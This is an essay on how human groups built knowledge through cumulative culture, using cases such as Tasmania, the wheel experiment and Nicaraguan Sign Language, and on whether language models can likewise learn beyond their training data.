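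The system also needs a way to decide which games are worth playing. Schaul suggests a critic that judges each game after the agent has played it for a while, which may be easier than designing a perfect game in advance. But that critic, too, has to remain aligned with the observer. If the agent both invents and chooses the games, its choices have no well-defined score, and Schaul leaves open whether a substitute, such as the agent's rate of learning, would be good enough.

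## How did human knowledge accumulate without an outside teacher?

Nobody outside humanity chose its problems or marked its answers. *A social path to human-like artificial intelligence* (Duéñez-Guzmán, Sadedin and colleagues, 2024) notes that human knowledge grew anyway, and that the process produced the text language models now train on. But early humans did have outside feedback. A badly made bow breaks and a poisonous root makes people ill, whatever anyone believes. Much of this feedback was slow and hard to interpret, yet groups somehow turned it into knowledge that no single member could have worked out.

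Anthropologists call this cumulative culture, meaning knowledge and technique that grow over generations beyond what one person could invent alone.

### Copying, variation, selection and retention

The standard account comes mainly from Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, who began modelling culture mathematically several decades ago. In their account, people learn from one another, their copies vary, some variants spread more than others, and the next generation starts from those. The psychologist Michael Tomasello compares this to a ratchet, because faithful copying keeps a group from losing its improvements.

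Copying has to be very accurate when a technique has many steps. *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (Henrich, 2004) describes how the hunters of Tierra del Fuego made bone-tipped arrows. The work took 14 steps, seven tools, four kinds of wood and six other materials, and a small error could ruin the arrow. A learner who copied each step correctly 95 percent of the time would get the whole sequence right only about half the time. With 99 percent accuracy per step, the learner would get it right 87 percent of the time.

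Variation comes from mistakes as well as deliberate experiments. Selection happens partly through practical results, such as which arrows fly straighter, and partly through people's choice of whom to copy. A young hunter who imitates the best hunter in the village doesn't need to know which of the older hunter's habits lead to success. Copying saves a lot of trial and error, but the young hunter may also pick up a useless ritual.

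Some researchers think selection plays a smaller part than this. *The dynamics of cultural systems* (Jansson, 2026) contrasts the standard account with cultural attraction theory, in which people rebuild what they learn instead of copying it, and their versions drift towards similar forms. Jansson himself stresses how well a new element fits with what a culture already has. The QWERTY keyboard survived attempts to replace it with more efficient designs because so many people had learned to type on it. A practice can therefore last even when better ones are available.

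### Improving a wheel without understanding it

Maxime Derex, Robert Boyd and two colleagues ran an experiment with French students to test how much people need to understand a technology in order to improve it. Scientific American covered the experiment in *Humans Can Improve Technology without Really Understanding It*. The students worked with a wheel that had four spokes, each with a weight that could sit at any of 12 positions, which gives $12^4$ or 20,736 arrangements. The wheel rolled down a sloping track about a metre long, and a computer timed the descent.

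The students worked in 14 chains of five. Each student had five tries and saw the previous student's last two arrangements and their speeds. Pay depended partly on how well the next student did. After their tries, each student predicted which wheel in each of ten pairs would be faster.

At their average speed, the first students' final wheels took about 29 seconds to travel a metre. By the fifth student, the time had fallen to about 25 seconds, which closed roughly 70 percent of the gap to the fastest possible wheel. The students' understanding did not improve, with the first students averaging 4.6 correct predictions out of ten and the last averaging 4.5.

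In another 14 chains, each student also wrote a short theory for the next. The wheels improved at about the same rate, and understanding barely changed. The wheel's speed depends on how close the weights are to the axle and whether the balance point starts high and towards the front. Of the 56 students who inherited a theory, only six received one that covered both factors. Another 15 received a theory about the distance from the axle, 17 received one about balance, and 18 received irrelevant advice. Students whose theory covered one factor mostly tried wheels that fitted it. They became better at predicting the effect of that factor and worse at predicting the effect of the other.

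This is good evidence that a technology can improve while its makers' explanations do not, but it doesn't show that understanding is useless. According to Scientific American, the anthropologist Olivier Morin objects that the students did not tinker at random, since they avoided arrangements that would obviously slow the wheel. Derex and his colleagues accept that intelligence plays some role, and Boyd still thinks the balance of evidence favours culture. The wheel was also an easy case for selection, because timing it gave a clear result within half a minute. Someone who changes a glue recipe may wait years to find out whether the joints hold.

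The experiment also didn't include a comparison with one student who had 25 tries alone, so it can't show whether a chain of people does better than a single person who works for just as long.

### Passing on knowledge in words

*Learning to solve complex tasks by growing knowledge culturally across generations* (Tessler, Madeano and colleagues, 2021) did make that comparison. Eighty people, in ten chains of eight, played ten unfamiliar video games. They knew which keys to press but not the rules. In one game, a player had to pick up a key and reach a door while avoiding monsters. Each player had two lives per game and then edited a message for the next player, who started the game from the beginning.

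The first players won almost 20 levels across the ten games, and each later generation won about 1.5 more on average. Later players also needed fewer key presses to finish a level. The typical message grew from two sentences to six. About 80 percent of the edits, measured in characters, were additions, and players who had done well made the most changes.

The messages also protected the chains from bad luck. Sometimes a player failed the first level of a game that the previous player had completed. That player often left the message largely unchanged, which preserved the knowledge in it, so the next player could succeed with it.

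Tessler and colleagues compared the chains with people from another study who had played alone with unlimited lives. In most games, the average chain reached the same level as the average lone player, after about the same number of lives. The two groups also found the same games hard. The comparison is only approximate, because the lone players were paid differently and had more reason to take risks. Still, it suggests that very little knowledge was lost in passing it on. The chains did no better than one person with the same number of attempts, so their advantage is that they can continue for longer than a human lifetime.

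Words helped in the games but not with the wheel. One reason may be that a game has separate rules, such as which blocks can be pushed, so knowing half of them is better than knowing none. The wheel's two effects interact, and a theory about one discouraged students from exploring the other. The most helpful messages in the games stated concrete rules and tactics, which players could test at once. However, Tessler and colleagues had no chains in which players learned by watching, so their experiment doesn't show that the progress depended on language.

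### How a population can lose skills

The ratchet can also slip. Henrich built a mathematical model of how this might happen after a population shrinks. Suppose everyone in a new generation of $N$ learners tries to copy the most skilled person in the last one. Most do worse. Their typical result is an amount $a$ below their model's skill, but the results vary by an amount that depends on $b$, and a few learners get lucky and surpass the original. (Henrich assumes a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long tail of unusually good results.)

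The best of $N$ draws from this distribution is on average $b\ln N$ above the mean. The learners' mean is in turn $a-0.577b$ below the person they copied. The average skill $\bar z$ therefore changes in each generation by

$$\Delta\bar z=b\ln N-(a-0.577b)=-a+b\,(0.577+\ln N).$$

Copying losses pull skill down, while a larger population pulls it up because its best member is likely to be more exceptional. More varied attempts also help, since only the best one needs to succeed. Skill grows if

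$$N>e^{\,a/b-0.577}.$$

For a craft with $a/b=7$, the threshold is about 616 learners. Only about one learner in 1,100 surpasses the person they copied, so a group of 616 produces such a learner in fewer than half of its generations. The gains in those generations are just large enough to offset the smaller, more frequent losses in the others.

The table gives the change in average skill per generation, in units of $b$, for this craft and a harder one.

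| Learners | Craft with $a/b=7$ | Craft with $a/b=8$ |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | −0.43 | −1.43 |
| 800 | +0.26 | −0.74 |
| 4,000 | +1.87 | +0.87 |

If the number of learners fell from 4,000 to 800, the easier craft would improve more slowly, while the harder one would start to decline. A larger population can make up for poor copying, but because of the logarithm, each increase of one in $a/b$ requires about 2.7 times as many learners. The harder craft therefore needs nearly 1,700 to avoid declining.

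### Did this happen in Tasmania?

Henrich's example was Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from mainland Australia between about 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, the Aboriginal Tasmanians had about 24 kinds of tools. People across the strait had nearly all of these and hundreds more, including fishing nets, boomerangs and barbed spears. One Tasmanian site had three stone tools for every bone tool 7,000 years ago and 15 for every bone tool 3,000 years later. Bone tools then disappeared. Meanwhile, some stone tools became finer, as the model would predict for easier skills.

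Henrich estimated that there were about 4,000 Tasmanians when Europeans arrived, of whom roughly 800 would have been learning any one skill. That is above the threshold for a craft with $a/b=7$. The model predicts losses only for skills with $a/b$ above about 7.3, and nobody has measured this ratio for any Tasmanian skill.

He also considered whether the Tasmanians had given up tools they no longer needed in their climate. He found this hard to believe because hunters in Tierra del Fuego, which is colder, used bows, nets, sewn clothing and many bone tools.

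Archaeologists have challenged both the model and the history. Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, say that bone points are the only kind of artefact the Tasmanians are known to have stopped making. People made them by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on a rough surface. The Tasmanians kept making woven baskets, seaworthy bark canoes and waterproof shelters, which were all harder, so a shortage of skilled teachers is a poor explanation for the loss of bone points. Many of the other missing tools may never have been made in Tasmania.

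Vaesen and colleagues also doubt that people learned from the most skilled member of the whole population. Studies of small-scale societies suggest that children learn mainly from their parents, and if everyone does, the effect of population size disappears. A shrinking group could also compensate by practising more.

Henrich, Boyd and colleagues replied in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution* that people learn from their parents at first but later copy others who do better. Henrich's original paper had already covered a mixture of the two. If learners copy the best person only a fraction $p$ of the time, the change is $p$ times as fast, but the threshold stays the same. This fairly answers the criticism of the model. Henrich, Boyd and colleagues left the archaeological evidence on Tasmania for a separate paper and said that little in the theory depended on that case.

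Comparisons between societies have not settled the matter either. Vaesen and colleagues found eight studies that tested population size alongside another possible cause of complex technology, and six showed no effect of population. Henrich and colleagues reply that the relevant population is everyone who shares information, and that a census of one group misses its contacts with neighbours. This is reasonable but makes the theory harder to test. *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* (Collard, Ruttle and colleagues, 2013) did find that larger populations had more varied and complex tools in a sample of 40 farming and herding groups. According to *Modelling effects of inter-group contact on links between population size and cultural complexity*, population may matter more in such societies than among hunter-gatherers.

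Querbes, Vaesen and Houkes (2014), in *Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture*, found that population matters much less in the models when complexity means how strongly a tool's parts depend on one another than when it means how hard the tool is to copy.

An experiment with paper planes suggests that having more teachers can even hinder learning. In *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution*, planes flew further over the generations when learners saw one earlier plane, but not when they saw two or four. The larger groups had produced better planes to copy, but the learners may have had too much to remember. Those who saw one plane improved about as much as people who practised alone, as in the video games.

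A small group can lose a skill when the few people who know it die. But there is only weak evidence that such losses, or poor copying, simplified Tasmanian technology in general.

### A new language in Nicaragua

A group can create a language without a teacher more easily than it can create tools, because words only have to work among the people who use them, while tools have to work in the physical world. Nicaraguan Sign Language is the best-documented case of a group creating a language this way.

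Until the late 1970s, most deaf Nicaraguans had little contact with one another. They communicated with their families through homesigns, gestures that each household made up. In 1977, a special school in Managua began teaching about 50 deaf children, and by 1983 more than 400 were attending two schools in the city. Their teachers had little success teaching them Spanish through lip-reading and finger-spelling. But the children signed to each other in the playground and on the school bus, and their homesigns began to merge into a shared system. Younger children who arrived later learned this system and made it more regular.

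In a 2004 paper, Ann Senghas, Sotaro Kita and Aslı Özyürek compared 30 deaf Nicaraguan signers from three successive groups of arrivals. The signers watched a cartoon in which a cat rolls down a steep street, and then retold it. Nicaraguans who could hear, gesturing as they spoke, showed the rolling and the descent in a single movement. The earliest signers usually did the same, but later arrivals more often used one sign for rolling and another for going down. Separate signs resemble the event less, but they let a signer combine "roll" with "up", or "walk" with "down", much as speakers of other languages combine words.

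No adult had taught the children to do this. Their case shows that learners can end up with a more systematic language than the one they were exposed to. The children probably kept whatever their playmates understood. A group that invents a sign also decides what it means, so it has no outside fact to discover, unlike someone guessing the gender of a French noun.

We can't tell from this case whether children split such movements into parts because of an inborn capacity for language or because of more general habits of learning. These children also had modern human brains, which had evolved in a species that already used language. They lived among hearing people who gestured and shared customs, surroundings that the first humans to speak did not have. A community evidently mattered too, since deaf people who grew up without one kept their homesigns but did not develop a comparable language.

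Creating a language also doesn't give people other knowledge, such as how to count. In tests, deaf Nicaraguan adults who used only homesigns, and so had never learned a sequence of counting words, could not reliably match the number of objects in a group larger than three, even though they had jobs and handled money. People elsewhere had invented counting and handed it down, and these adults did not acquire it just by being intelligent and living among people who count.

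### What science added

Everyday experience gives poor feedback about many things, such as what the planets orbit or why sailors fall ill. Science improved that feedback by creating tests that a wrong idea would visibly fail.

Instruments made new facts observable. In Ptolemy's astronomy, the Sun and planets circled the Earth, and astronomers added more circles to the model when observations disagreed with it. Jansson uses this as an example of a system that grew more strained as people patched it. In the usual version of the model, Venus always stayed between the Earth and the Sun, so it could never appear nearly full. In 1610, Galileo saw a nearly full Venus through his telescope. The observation ruled out Ptolemy's arrangement but didn't show which arrangement was right, because it was also consistent with Tycho Brahe's, in which the planets circled the Sun and the Sun circled the Earth.

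Controlled experiments help identify causes. In 1747, the naval surgeon James Lind divided 12 sailors with scurvy into six pairs and gave each pair a different remedy, such as cider, vinegar, sea water, or oranges and lemons. The pair who ate the fruit recovered fastest. With only two men per treatment, luck could have played a part, but the comparison was a much better test than the usual practice of giving everyone the same remedy and seeing who survived.

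The British navy began issuing lemon juice widely in 1795, and scurvy became rare in the fleet. In the 1860s, it switched to Caribbean limes, whose juice contained much less vitamin C. Nobody knew about vitamins, and many doctors thought that the acid prevented scurvy. Steamships had made voyages shorter, so few people noticed the mistake until an Arctic expedition suffered badly from scurvy in 1875 and 1876. The failure led some doctors to doubt citrus fruit altogether. People had found a cure through selection, but without the right explanation they could not tell which changes to it were safe. In 1907, two Norwegian researchers showed that guinea pigs also get scurvy. Scientists could then test foods quickly, and they identified the vitamin about 25 years later.

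Publication lets many people build on a result or challenge it. The Royal Society's journal, *Philosophical Transactions*, began in 1665, and such journals made knowledge depend less on being passed from master to apprentice. Like the messages in the video games, a paper can be useful to a later reader even if nobody in between understood it, but print preserves errors equally well.

Replication is meant to remove those errors. In 1903, the French physicist René Blondlot reported a new kind of radiation, which he called N-rays. Many other scientists soon said they had seen its effects, which were slight changes in brightness judged by eye. The American physicist Robert Wood visited Blondlot's laboratory in 1904 and secretly removed an essential prism from the experiment. Blondlot and his assistant continued to report the same readings. The earlier confirmations were weak evidence because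 the observers knew what they were supposed to see.

Scientists have often neglected replication. A large group of psychologists repeated 100 published studies and reported in 2015 that 36 percent of the repeats gave statistically significant results, compared with 97 percent of the originals. Journals had been selecting for striking results as well as true ones. Science can correct itself, but only if people check published results and others reward them for it.

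### The Italian school of algebraic geometry

Mathematicians cannot test theorems against the physical world. Before proof checkers existed, a theorem was accepted when other mathematicians found its proof convincing. This worked well on the whole, but it could fail, as it did in the Italian school of algebraic geometry.

The school flourished from about 1885 to 1935. It studied surfaces defined by polynomial equations, such as the sphere $x^2+y^2+z^2=1$ and much more complicated ones. Guido Castelnuovo and Federigo Enriques sorted these surfaces into a few broad families, largely by 1914. They relied on a strong geometric intuition, built by working through many examples, and often argued from what should happen in a typical case without proving that exceptions didn't invalidate the conclusion. Their classification was essentially right, and Kunihiko Kodaira put it on modern foundations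 and extended it in the 1960s.

The trouble began when the school's members trusted this intuition in areas where they had fewer examples. In 1905, Enriques published a proof of a central theorem about surfaces. Henri Poincaré proved the theorem by different methods in 1910, so the theorem itself was not in doubt. In 1921, Francesco Severi, by then a leading figure in the school, pointed out a serious gap in Enriques's argument. The two men argued about it for years, and neither found a satisfactory geometric proof.

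Other claims turned out to be false. In 1946, Severi published an argument that a surface of degree six can have at most 52 nodes, which are points where the surface pinches together like two cones meeting at their tips. In 1996, Wolf Barth constructed one with 65 nodes. Severi had also claimed in the 1930s that a certain way of classifying sets of points on a surface always gives a space of finite dimension. David Mumford proved in 1968 that the dimension is infinite for many surfaces.

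Peer judgement failed partly because the peers had learned to think alike. Readers with the same training found the same steps obvious and were likely to overlook the same exception, so their agreement added little evidence. Severi's authority probably made criticism harder too. The more useful checks came from people who used other methods, such as Poincaré, and from explicit examples like Barth's surface, whose nodes anyone with the skill can verify.

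Oscar Zariski, who had studied with the Italian geometers in Rome, wrote a survey of their work on surfaces in 1935. While trying to set out the proofs clearly, he became convinced that many were incomplete. He spent much of the following decade rebuilding the subject on modern algebra, which required mathematicians to state their assumptions and deal with exceptional cases. André Weil and later Alexander Grothendieck took this rebuilding further. The new methods were harder to learn and much less visual, but mathematicians could use them to establish which of the old theorems were true, and found that a great many were.

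## What does the human record show about language models, and what does it not?

Nobody outside mathematics told Zariski that the Italian proofs were incomplete. Mathematicians made the mistakes, noticed them and repaired the subject, and people gained the rest of their knowledge without an outside teacher too. A defender of the from-scratch claim can therefore argue from human history:

1. The first people had no books, and no older civilisation to learn from.
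2. Their descendants built up a large body of knowledge by trying things, keeping what worked and teaching it to one another.
3. Therefore, a learner can gain knowledge without starting from an existing body of it.

The premises are true, and the conclusion follows that not all knowledge has to come from earlier knowledge. But this conclusion is about some learners, and it doesn't establish anything about language models in particular. Extending the argument from people to language models requires the further premise that language models share whatever enabled people to gain knowledge that didn't come from earlier knowledge.

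Human history is a closer match for the replacement claim. A physicist reads thousands of pages by other people and then discovers something that isn't in any of those pages, which is roughly what a pretrained model would have to do.

### Mathematicians in a locked building

Steven Byrnes, who works on neuroscience and AI safety, has considered what the missing premise would have to cover. In *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (2025), he imagines locking a group of mathematicians in a building for a month with pens and paper. They come out knowing more mathematics, although nobody gave them any new data.

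AlphaZero also improves the longer it runs, but it relies on the exact rules of its game, much as AlphaProof relies on the proof checker Lean. But human mathematicians developed nearly all of their subject before proof checkers existed. Byrnes thinks they did it through discernment, his term for an internal sense of whether an idea is plausible, elegant and consistent with what one already knows. People can use discernment in any field, including law, macroeconomics and military strategy, which have no equivalent of Lean.

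Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, argued that a system can teach itself if it judges answers better than it produces them. Byrnes agrees but thinks the argument overlooks how people's judgment also improves with practice, even when nobody tells them whether they are right. One of his examples is the mathematician Grothendieck, who wrote that he felt slow and clumsy beside colleagues who picked up new ideas with ease. Yet he was exceptionally good at judging which ideas made sense, and he rebuilt the foundations of a large part of mathematics. When Song and colleagues had models mark their own work, the models stopped improving after two or three rounds. A model whose judgment kept improving along with its answers might not plateau this way.

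Byrnes compares new evidence to fuel and judgment to the engine and steering wheel, and he doesn't claim that judgment can replace experiments. Natural selection works without judgment, but only because it goes through an extraordinary number of trials. Some scientists make much more lasting progress per measurement than others because they choose better measurements and understand the results better. Sometimes they don't need a new measurement, because the data they want has already been published with a poor analysis.

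But mathematicians in a locked building still have some checks besides their own judgment. Suppose one of them notices that $n^2+n+41$ is prime for every $n$ from 0 to 39. The pattern looks reliable, but a minute's calculation shows that $n=40$ gives 1,681, which is $41^2$. Pen and paper worked as a crude verifier, of a kind the Italian geometers lacked when they ran short of examples. The history of mathematics is therefore weak evidence that judgment can keep improving with nothing to correct it, but much better evidence that people can make a great deal of progress with checks that are slower and less complete than Lean. Mathematicians also decided for themselves which questions were worth asking, which a proof checker can't do.

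### Learning that lasts

Byrnes accepts that language models have some internal judgment, since chatbots can often distinguish plausible ideas from implausible ones. In 2025 he complained that they didn't build on this judgment. A person who realises a belief is wrong can drop it for good, and the next edition of a textbook leaves out ideas that have failed. A language model can retain a correction only in its context window (the text it can process at once) or through further training.

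In 2026, he also argued that a model can't acquire this kind of lasting learning by imitation. Suppose a program learns the Atari game Breakout by trial and error, starting from random weights and improving over a million updates. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, trains on a record of this whole process by predicting the program's next move. Its developers then freeze its weights and let it play. The transformer may play about as well as the program did at some stage in the record. But to keep improving as the program would, it would have to reproduce the effects of millions of weight changes while its own weights stayed fixed.

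In theory, an ideal imitator that considered every possible program would identify the learning algorithm and run it, but training a transformer only finds the fixed network that comes closest. Byrnes concludes that the only practical way to find out what millions of learning steps produce is to carry them out.

Byrnes makes the same distinction for people. A model can write like Joe as he is today, or like Joe after a month of studying category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics. But it can't change as Joe does over that month, at least not in a way that would extend to years of work on a completely new subject. Byrnes also doubts that a longer context window would help. He thinks a model given a giant textbook on a science unlike anything in its training data couldn't criticise the ideas or build on them. People can't absorb linear algebra in one reading either, but they can spend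 weeks on it and end up thinking differently.

This leads Byrnes to imagine the "country of geniuses in a datacenter" that some AI developers expect, sealed for a century with a virtual world for its inhabitants. He expects that human-like geniuses would found new sciences and schools of philosophy, but that language models with frozen weights would not, however much text they could process at once.

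The thought experiment slightly overstates what the geniuses could achieve. They could advance mathematics and philosophy and find better explanations for the data they had taken in with them, but they couldn't make new observations of the outside world, such as measuring the boiling point of a new solvent or asking a French speaker about a noun. The argument about frozen weights is plausible, though nobody has established how much a model can learn within its context window. The argument's main limitation is that developers don't have to keep the weights frozen.

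### Could each model teach the next?

Some readers replied that no human brain has lasted for thousands of years either. People die, and their students start again from textbooks. In the same way, a million copies of a model could each work for a week, and their developers could use the results to train the next model. Another reply was that agents already run code, analyse data and reach new conclusions. A developer could also avoid model collapse by training on finished work instead of everything the model writes, just as students learn from textbooks and not from researchers' raw notebooks.

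Byrnes agrees that such a loop would count as lasting learning, because the weights change. But he doubts that it would work for long in a closed system. The model would sometimes select its own mistakes, and training on them would make it more confident in them. This would cause further mistakes, so the model would get worse over many rounds.

Whether this happens depends on how quickly errors spread and how quickly something removes them. Suppose a model has $W_t$ wrong beliefs. In each round, every wrong belief leads to $k$ new ones on average, a review removes a fraction $c$ of the total, and $s$ unrelated mistakes then slip in. The number in the next round is

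$$W_{t+1}=(1-c)(1+k)\,W_t+s.$$

If $k$ is 0.1 and the review catches 5 percent of the errors, the number of errors grows by at least 4.5 percent a round and doubles within 16 rounds. If the review catches 20 percent and $s$ is 12, the number of errors settles at 100, whatever it was at first. The review has to catch a little over 9 percent to prevent runaway growth.

In these terms, Byrnes expects $c$ to be too low when the reviewer shares the author's wrong beliefs. The training experiments on closed loops mostly support him. For example, models that earned rewards for agreeing with their own majority answers eventually gave the same answer to almost every problem. But an agent that runs experiments can catch errors it would never notice by rereading its own work, and a system with such an agent isn't closed. Much of the disagreement therefore arises because Byrnes's prediction is about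 a closed system, while his critics mostly describe one that gets feedback from outside.

Byrnes also thinks that many of the agents' new conclusions don't really go beyond their training data. Anyone can imagine a pink fuzzy microphone falling from a helicopter into a stadium full of rabbits without having seen it, because the parts are familiar. He suggests that if an outsider can read a result and understand it at once, it is new only as a combination of familiar parts. Some of the proofs from 2026 clearly pass this test, since mathematicians are still struggling to understand them. But a proof can be hard to follow because it is long or badly written, even if it contains no new concepts.

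Researchers could try a version of the sealed data centre with models whose knowledge stops at a known date. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) describes one, talkie, a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens of English text published before 1930. *Introducing talkie* proposes testing whether such models can arrive at later ideas, such as Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computable numbers or the 1942 patent for xerography, the process behind photocopying. Turing's paper would be the fairer test for a sealed system because it required no new observations. Each talkie in a series could train on selected work from the previous one, with no later human text. Telling a current model to ignore everything after 1930 would not be enough, since *Time Machine Experiments* warns that this doesn't reliably remove what the model knows.

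### What gets lost in a summary

Models may also lose knowledge when they pass it on. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (Liu, 2026) measured this with an experiment based on the video-game chains of Tessler and colleagues. Liu built 56 small text worlds with hidden rules. One world has two dials, two buttons and four lamps, and the player must discover that two of the lamps show how to set the dials. The rules of each world fit into 300 characters. A model that received the rules reached the goal in 95.8 percent of its attempts, compared with 0.6 percent without them.

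In one version, a single agent played eight lives and kept its full history. In another, eight agents formed a chain, in which each played one life and left a note of up to 300 characters for the next. All six models in the study learned less in the chain, where after eight lives they had reached only the level a lone agent reached after about four. Human chains had kept up with lone players, but the people in those chains could write longer messages and had two lives each. The two experiments therefore don't show that people are better than language models at passing on what they learn.

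Liu also found that changing agents did no harm if the new agent received the complete record of earlier lives. In another version, the agents still passed on only 300 characters, but the writer of each note could first read the complete record. With the stronger models, this recovered 70 to 82 percent of the loss in the worlds where the loss was largest. One model's notes then covered 47 percent of the rules, up from 24 percent. Telling the writers to record their evidence, or to list what was confirmed and what was still open, made little difference.

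Most of the damage therefore came from summarising summaries. Some rules only become apparent over several lives, and an agent that has seen one life and a short note can't work them out. Scientists partly solve this problem by keeping old papers and data that later readers can re-examine. Developers could do the same by training each model on the original records as well as on its predecessor's conclusions. This weakens Byrnes's pessimism slightly, since one cause of failure has a remedy. But Liu's agents could see how far they had got from a row of marks on the screen, and a model founding a new science would have no such guide.

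### What did culture add?

A related dispute concerns what set people apart from other animals. It began with the idea of a "sharp left turn", a sudden jump in AI abilities that safety measures fail to keep up with. Some researchers think such a jump is likely because human abilities grew so suddenly by the standards of evolution. Pope argued in 2023 that human abilities grew this way because culture let people pass on some of what they learned. Other animals lose most of what they learn when they die, and their genes change only slightly from one generation to the next.

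Pope assumes that a brain makes two small updates a second, or about 1.2 billion over a 20-year generation. Even if only one ten-thousandth of the resulting knowledge survives, culture advances about 100,000 times as fast as biological evolution by his estimate. AI developers already pass knowledge from one model to the next through training data, so he sees no similar bottleneck whose removal would cause a sudden jump. His account also lends some support to the missing premise about language models, because if people's great advantage was that they could pass on knowledge, language models have it too.

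One critic replied that nobody understands how human culture developed well enough to draw such conclusions. Many animals teach their young or let them imitate. In parts of a monkey's brain, about 10 percent of the neurons respond both when the monkey does something with its hands and when it sees another do the same, which could let a young monkey learn a lot by watching. If other species lacked only a better way to pass on knowledge, it is surprising that they didn't develop one. Fire, language and cooperation may each have mattered as much. Our ancestors may also have been able to learn plenty from one another long before they had ideas especially worth passing on. A commenter defended Pope by pointing out that animals' teaching and imitation convey much less than speech, and that animals don't keep improving what they learn from earlier generations.

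Byrnes objects that Pope explains how people generate and transmit ideas but neglects selection and accumulation. When Perez and colleagues had models retell stories without selection, the stories only drifted.

Two experiments suggest that groups of models can do more than this under the right conditions. *GlossoGen* (2026) reports that agents invented a variety of languages, some of which could then spread to weaker agents that couldn't invent them alone. In *TerraLingua* (2026), agents in a simulated world built on one another's creations and set up institutions, but only when they faced ecological pressure, had limited cognitive abilities and shared lasting artefacts. Otherwise, their societies collapsed or stopped developing. The agents were language models pretrained on text about languages and institutions, so neither experiment shows that models could create a culture from nothing.

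### Do models only pass knowledge on?

Alison Gopnik, a developmental psychologist at Berkeley, and her colleagues have argued that models lack a different part of culture, innovation. Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik (2023), in *Imitation versus Innovation*, describe language models as cultural technologies that, like writing, print and libraries, help people pass on what others have found. Cultural progress also requires innovation, which depends on contact with the outside world. Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025), in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, call discussing large models as intelligent agents "fundamentally misconceived". Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi developed the view further in *AI as Social Technology* (2026).

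Yiu and colleagues tested this claim. In one test, people and language models had to choose a substitute for a missing tool. For instance, someone needs to hold a hot cup of coffee without a sleeve and can choose a coffee lid, a plant pot or a succulent. The lid usually goes with coffee, but the pot works as a substitute. Children aged three to seven chose the useful object 85.2 percent of the time, and adults did so 95.7 percent of the time. The models did considerably worse, although they were nearly as good as people at saying which objects usually go together.

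Gjerde, Cheung and Lagnado (2025) report a later score of 75.9 percent for GPT-4 in *Reasoning about Affordances*. They point out that GPT-4 scored closer to the children than the children did to the adults, yet nobody concluded that children can't innovate. They also wrote 20 new problems, each with four options, two of them misleading. For example, someone without a hammer would have to choose a saucepan over a screwdriver. When told to assess each object in turn, GPT-4o scored 85 percent, less than one point below the average of 100 adults. Without that instruction, it scored 12 to 14 points below that average.

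In another test, a machine lights up when the right objects are placed on it, and the rule may require any one of them or all of them together. Four-year-olds in the earlier research worked out the rule by experimenting, but models that received the children's observations in words struggled. According to *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (2026), a 2025 study found that language-model agents could identify the "any" rule but not the "all" rule. Adults tend to make the same mistake when they only watch, but young children don't. The models may have learned this tendency from text that adults wrote.

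*Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists* (Samiei, Yiu and colleagues, 2026), which Gopnik also co-wrote, repeated this test with newer models. Adults and models chose their own experiments with four objects. The table shows how often each group identified both the rule and the right objects.

| Learner | "Any" rule | "All" rule |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 48 of 51 | 34 of 51 |
| GPT-5 | 24 of 24 | 22 of 24 |
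| GPT-5 mini | 23 of 24 | 15 of 24 |
| DeepSeek's reasoning model | 24 of 24 | 8 of 24 |
| DeepSeek's chat model | 11 of 24 | 1 of 24 |

GPT-5 did better than the average adult on both rules, while the other models did worse on the "all" rule. Samiei and colleagues stress that even strong models generally fell short of the top human performers, but they defined this group as people who got everything right, so no model could have scored higher. The number of experiments is a fairer comparison, and it also favours people. The top performers needed about 8.5 experiments to find an "all" rule, and GPT-5 needed 10.4 when it succeeded. GPT-5's 24 trials covered only six arrangements, four times each, so they are less informative than trials with 24 different people.

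Creative tool use is still difficult for models when they must do more than choose the right object. *CreativityBench* (2026) reports that ten leading models could often choose a plausible object but failed to identify which part of it to use or why it would work. The gains from using larger models soon became small.

On its own tests, the claim that language models transmit but don't innovate was a fair description of most models in 2023 but no longer fits the best ones. The solutions to Erdős's conjectures are further evidence against it. Innovation may still require contact with something outside the text. GPT-5 and later models learned partly through reinforcement learning, and in the machine test GPT-5 could run its own experiments. GPT-4o's success with tools is harder to explain this way, because the model came before OpenAI's reasoning models and had only the words of each problem.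 Yiu and colleagues suggested that if a model can reproduce an ability, people may also be able to acquire it through imitation. Choosing a saucepan to drive in a nail may be such an ability.

### Brains, bodies and other differences

People don't start with random weights. Evolution had been shaping nervous systems for hundreds of millions of years before anyone spoke, so human history is not a precedent for a blank network that learns everything in one training run. But evolution worked without human data, and what it passed on takes up little space. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, each worth at most two bits, which makes 750 megabytes. At four bytes per token, DeepSeek's 32 trillion tokens come to 128 terabytes, about 170,000 times as much. The genome is too small to hold that much text, but it can hold instructions for building a good learner. If current networks learn well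 enough, the lack of an evolved brain only makes training more expensive, but more data won't help a network that can't form the concepts it needs.

A child can use its body to run small experiments all day with little effort. Samiei and colleagues found that people did better when they saw the results of experiments they had chosen themselves. Under the "all" rule, 69 percent of these people identified the right objects, compared with 45 percent of those who only watched. In another group, people planned their own experiments but saw the results of somebody else's, and only 12 percent succeeded. A model that only reads about experiments is at best like the people who watched, but an agent with a computer or a laboratory can choose its own. Learning facts such as boiling points requires, in principle, some way to get information from the world, though proving theorems does not. Hands and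 eyes are one way to get it, and lacking them mostly makes learning harder rather than impossible.

If Byrnes is right, lasting learning matters in principle for a model with frozen weights. For a system that retrains its models, part of the problem is cost, because full retraining is expensive and small updates can overwrite earlier skills. But if the system can't distinguish good ideas from bad ones, spending more on retraining will only reinforce its errors faster.

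Human groups also benefit from disagreement. Poincaré could confirm Enriques's theorem because he used different methods. Suppose five reviewers each have a 50 percent chance of missing an error. If their judgments are independent, all five will miss it about 3 percent of the time. If they are copies of one model with the same blind spot, they will all miss it half the time. A million copies of one model are therefore not a substitute for a varied population of models. In principle, developers can create such a population by training models with different methods and data, but this costs more, and the models will still have a lot in common if they all learn from the same web pages.

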